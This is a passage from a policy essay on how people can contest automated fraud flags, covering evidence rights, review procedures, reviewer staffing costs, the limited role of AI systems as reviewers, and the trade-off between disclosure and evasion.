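Leaving the details open suits a law that covers everything from loans to exam cheating, but Joan then has to find out what her right means. A procedure without grounds is also weak, because a reviewer can meet every deadline while upholding decisions without examining them. For accusations with serious sanctions, the top right type is the most useful.

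Stewart proposes rights to evidence as well as explanation, and supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal disputes about algorithms. Of the disputes that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system's inputs, outputs or workings succeeded in 101 of 109, and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference to the outcome. In the one success without evidence, California reversed mass lockouts of unemployment claimants after a public outcry.

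Stewart acknowledges that these figures don't show that evidence caused the wins. Lawyers prefer cases they can prove, judges may order more disclosure in cases that already look strong, and one researcher classified every case. But it is hard to see how someone could regularly defeat an accusation without seeing the evidence for it.

Stewart's main proposal would let people run altered copies of their record through the model used to judge them. They would have 30 days to ask and could try up to 50 copies. If the organisation had deleted that version of the model, the presumption would favour the accused. Joan could remove the March departure and watch her score fall from 0.83 to, say, 0.35. This would prove that the flag depended on the departure, but she would still need the airline's note to prove that the departure was false. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access, along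 with a right to submit evidence that the model never used. They prove that using more evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the predictions with and without it are each as good as the evidence allows.

### Before any sanction

A process that combines these proposals with the evidence from experiments and deployed systems could start with the organisation checking the flag against its own records. The organisation would then write to the person and impose no sanction while it waits for an answer.

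How long the sanction should wait depends on who is still under suspicion. Let L be the money that a guilty person takes during the wait, and H the harm that a suspension would do to an innocent one. For the company's 14,450 flags, waiting does less damage than suspending everyone if

9,950 × H > 4,500 × L

which means that L is less than about 2.2 times H. If an independent reviewer has upheld the flags, only 995 innocent people remain alongside 4,050 guilty ones, and waiting is better only if L is less than a quarter of H. With £400 at risk and £300 of harm, the company should wait for the first review and then suspend. For a person who would miss the rent, the harm might be £2,000, and payments should continue until the final decision. If someone is emptying an account right now, the company can freeze it immediately, but the freeze should end after three days unless a reviewer renews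 it.

The notice should state what the organisation thinks the person did, the record it relied on, the rule this would break, the planned sanction and the deadline for a reply. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, distinguishes an *explanation*, which gives the facts behind an output, from a *justification*, which gives the norm that makes the output acceptable. A person can dispute either, so the notice needs both. Joan's notice could say: "Airline data suggest that you left the UK on 3 March and did not return. You can receive this benefit only while you live here. Did you take this flight?" She could answer by ticking a box. The notice should also say that software produced the flag and how often such flags are wrong.

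The organisation sends the evidence with the letter: every record it used about the person, the source of each record, the score and threshold, any earlier flags, and anything in the person's favour, such as clean results from previous screenings. It can remove the names of people who complained, and it does not have to send the model's code or its full list of warning signs.

### The review

The reviewer reads the claim, the records and the person's reply, and writes down a provisional verdict before seeing the system's score. The queue includes some unflagged files, so the reviewer can't assume that the system flagged every file in it. If the reply leaves a gap, the reviewer phones the person. If nobody replies, the reviewer tries another address or channel and then decides on the evidence, treating silence as a weak sign of guilt.

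A second reviewer then reads every upheld case. EDPS distinguishes between a second reader who checks the first reader's decision and one who judges the case separately, without knowing that decision. Separate judgement is better suited to accusations, because firearms examiners disagreed much more often when they worked blind. The organisation should also include some dismissed cases, or the second reviewer will know that the first upheld them all.

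Both reviewers can work for the organisation, as long as their manager gets no credit for money saved or frauds found. The people who hear appeals should work for a separate body whose funding does not depend on how many appeals it receives or who wins them, although having an outside employer does not give them new evidence. EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit or rotate terms in oversight roles, which would make it harder for reviewers to grow close to the office they check.

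Forty-five minutes is a reasonable starting point for reading a short file and reaching a decision. An organisation can refine this figure by giving reviewers different amounts of time on planted cases with known answers and finding the point at which more time stops improving their decisions. The limit should apply to the average time per case, so that a reviewer can spend three hours on a difficult one without missing a target.

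### After the decision

Each reviewer must be able to dismiss a flag without a manager's approval. If the evidence is inconclusive, the accused person wins. If a decision is reversed after a sanction, the organisation that imposed the sanction must restore the money or account, correct the false record, and notify every other organisation that received the accusation. Each of those organisations must confirm that it has acted on the reversal.

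Reviewers should have to give written reasons whether they uphold or dismiss a flag, so that neither is the easy option. The reasons should list the evidence considered, answer the person's main points and explain how the software's output affected the decision. A statement such as "The evidence supports the original decision" would not be enough. In Joan's case, the reviewer would have to explain why an airline's note that she never boarded doesn't settle whether she left.

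The organisation then reinvestigates a random sample of unappealed sanctions, including those against people who never replied, and compares the results by group. EDPS warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and does nothing for people outside the sample. Sampling can therefore be used to measure mistakes and find their causes, but it can't replace the earlier reviews.

Finally, someone must look for other people with the same problem. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that challenging one decision can uncover systemic errors, and Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls for remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule. After every reversal, the reviewer would record the cause. If the cause is a rule or a data source, an official outside the fraud team would search for other cases it affected and reopen them without waiting for appeals, and could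 switch the rule off in the meantime. Nobody in Michigan or Australia had this job. If Joan wins because she never used her ticket, the official would look for other cases where the only evidence of departure is an online check-in.

### Staffing 14,450 flags

A full-time reviewer who spends six hours a day on cases for 220 days a year has 1,320 hours for review. If an office gives all 14,450 flags to one such reviewer, that person can spend an average of about five and a half minutes on each, even if the office's policy requires careful review.

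The full process needs much more. In this calculation, each reviewer upholds 90% of correct flags and 10% of wrong ones, like the independent reviewer in the earlier example. Both reviewers must uphold a flag before the company closes the account. The number of appeals is a guess.

| Task | Cases | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review of every flag | 14,450 | 45 | 10,838 |
| Second review of 5,045 upheld flags and 500 dismissed ones | 5,545 | 45 | 4,159 |
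| Appeals | 500 | 180 | 1,500 |
| Random review of unappealed sanctions | 400 | 120 | 800 |
| Total | | | 17,296 |

This requires about 13 reviewers, who cost about £690,000 a year at £40 an hour, including overheads. Before any appeals, the two reviews clear about 9,850 innocent people, at about £61 each, and also clear 855 guilty ones. About 3,645 guilty people and 100 innocent ones still face a sanction, so 97% of the remaining accusations are correct, which meets the ten-to-one standard. The result would be worse if both reviewers relied on the same misleading file, as in Joan's case.

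Appeals and random review take only 13% of the hours, so dropping them would save little time. Screening more often takes far more time. If the company produced 14,450 flags every month instead of every year, it would need about 157 reviewers.

A company that can't afford this can raise the threshold. The figures depend on the model, but they might look like this:

| Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Total flags | Precision | Guilty people missed | Hours for the first review |
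|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 14,450 | 31% | 500 | 10,838 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 8,975 | 45% | 1,000 | 6,731 |
| 65% | 0.2% | 5,240 | 62% | 1,750 | 3,930 |

If the company moves from the first row to the second, it misses another 500 guilty people. For each of them, it saves about £330 of review time and avoids accusing ten innocent people. The next increase saves only about £150 and spares four innocent people for each additional guilty person missed. A company might well make the first change but not the second. After the first change, it could also keep the same staff and spend 72 minutes reviewing each flag instead of 45.

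Raising the threshold helps people least when their records are badly wrong. A second phantom trip could have pushed Joan's score to 0.95, which would have kept her on the list after a higher threshold had removed most of the other innocent people.

### AI systems as reviewers

A company could also have an AI system do some of the reading. The system could go through all of a 200-page file, find the one document that contradicts the flag, and compare the allegation with the rules, which people in the emissions experiment did poorly. It could also translate the letter for the accused person and list the documents that would answer the allegation. After a reversal, it could search thousands of old files for the same fault.

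A second model may repeat the first system's mistakes. If both use the same travel record, both will indicate that Joan left. If both were trained on past investigations that counted unanswered letters as fraud, both will tend to flag people who move house often. They may also respond to the same features of a text, as when all seven detectors in the 2023 test flagged the same 18 human-written essays. Buying the second model from another developer doesn't solve this, since Kohli's nine models from seven developers were equivalent to about two independent judges.

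If an AI reviewer upheld 95% of the company's correct flags and 70% of its wrong ones, treating its agreement as confirmation would produce 11,240 "confirmed" accusations, of which only 38% would be correct. But the same reviewer would be useful for dismissing flags. It would clear 2,985 innocent people and only 225 guilty ones, and save human reviewers about 2,400 hours. This suggests a rule that an AI system may dismiss a flag or pass it to a person, but may not uphold one. The company would still need to have people review a random sample of the dismissals, in case the system clears some kinds of offender too easily.

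Giving the AI reviewer a different task from the first system would also help. The office could ask it for innocent explanations of Joan's file and the evidence that would test each one, instead of asking again whether she has moved to Spain. One likely explanation would be that she never used her ticket, which a phone call could check. Some suggestions will be far-fetched, but a person can check them against documents more easily than they could check a second score.

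Diakopoulos takes a stricter view, arguing that AI systems can't and shouldn't referee challenges to themselves because these are arguments over facts and norms. The claim that they shouldn't is persuasive when the accusing organisation also controls the referee. The claim that they can't is less convincing for plain questions of fact, such as whether invoices cover the weeks when someone was supposedly abroad. Whether a missed form deserves the loss of a year's benefit is a question of norms, and a person should be accountable for that judgment.

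### Cost and delay

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training several models, opening them to queries and answering every submission could be costly. But they argue that without this support the right to contest a decision may mean nothing, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

Stewart adds that most people won't use the rights. Americans have been able to dispute their credit records since 1970, and about 4% of consumers with active credit do so each year, at a cost of $5 to $10 per dispute. That comparison is somewhat optimistic, because a $5 dispute can't involve much investigation and people accused of fraud have more reason to respond than people with an error in a credit file. A safer figure for planning is £30, the cost of a 45-minute review. Cheaper procedures already leave the accused with missed rent and hours on the telephone,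 which don't appear in the organisation's budget.

A better objection is that guilty people can exploit delay, since someone who knows that payments continue during a review has a reason to reply late and ask for extensions. Fixed deadlines limit this, and the office can recover the money afterwards from people who still have it. But organisations delay too. Diakopoulos cites research on disputes in which operators withheld information, restricted the ways to complain and deliberately dragged out the process. Deadlines should therefore bind both sides. If the organisation hasn't decided within 28 days of receiving a reply, any suspension should end, although the enquiry can continue. The organisation would then bear the financial loss from its own backlog, which falls on the accused person under most existing schemes.

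### Would disclosure help offenders evade detection?

Fraud investigators worry that anything they tell Joan will also reach future fraudsters. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical model. Stewart adds that American civil rights groups have long sent matched pairs of testers to landlords to detect discrimination, without teaching anyone to cheat.

Neither answer is enough for fraud. An offender can find a useful threshold without mapping the whole model. If the office flags absences above a certain number of weeks, six queries can find that number anywhere between 1 and 52, because each query halves the range. Fraud also differs from housing discrimination, because a tenant who learns that a landlord discriminates can't use that knowledge to commit an offence. Stewart treats fraud detection as an exception, in which licensed representatives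 would test the model for the accused person, after a delay if necessary, and report only what matters to the case.

A better reply is that Joan mostly needs to see the record used against her, rather than the rule that flagged it. A guilty claimant would learn little from "Our data show that you left on 3 March", because she already knows when she moved to Spain. The sentence does reveal that the office uses travel data, but the British government has already published that. The threshold and the weight of each warning sign are more sensitive, so they could be shown only to the representative.

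Some checks are also much easier to get around than others. A fraudster who learns that the office checks for a return flight has to buy one, and one who learns that it looks for lessons taught in Leeds would practically have to live there. But if the company looks for several accounts opened on one device, the fraudster only has to borrow another phone. An organisation can freely disclose the checks that are hard to get around and reveal the easy ones only to its representatives and regulators. An accusation that rests entirely on checks the organisation won't reveal to anyone shouldn't be enough for a sanction.

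Some evasion will probably remain, and the organisation should weigh it against the benefits of disclosure. If fuller letters helped 250 of the company's 4,500 flagged fraudsters to invent a convincing story, but let an extra 30% of the 9,950 innocent people (2,985) clear themselves, about twelve innocent people would be cleared for every fraudster who escaped. Secrecy would be the better policy only if the company considered a missed fraud more than about twelve times as bad as a wrongful sanction.
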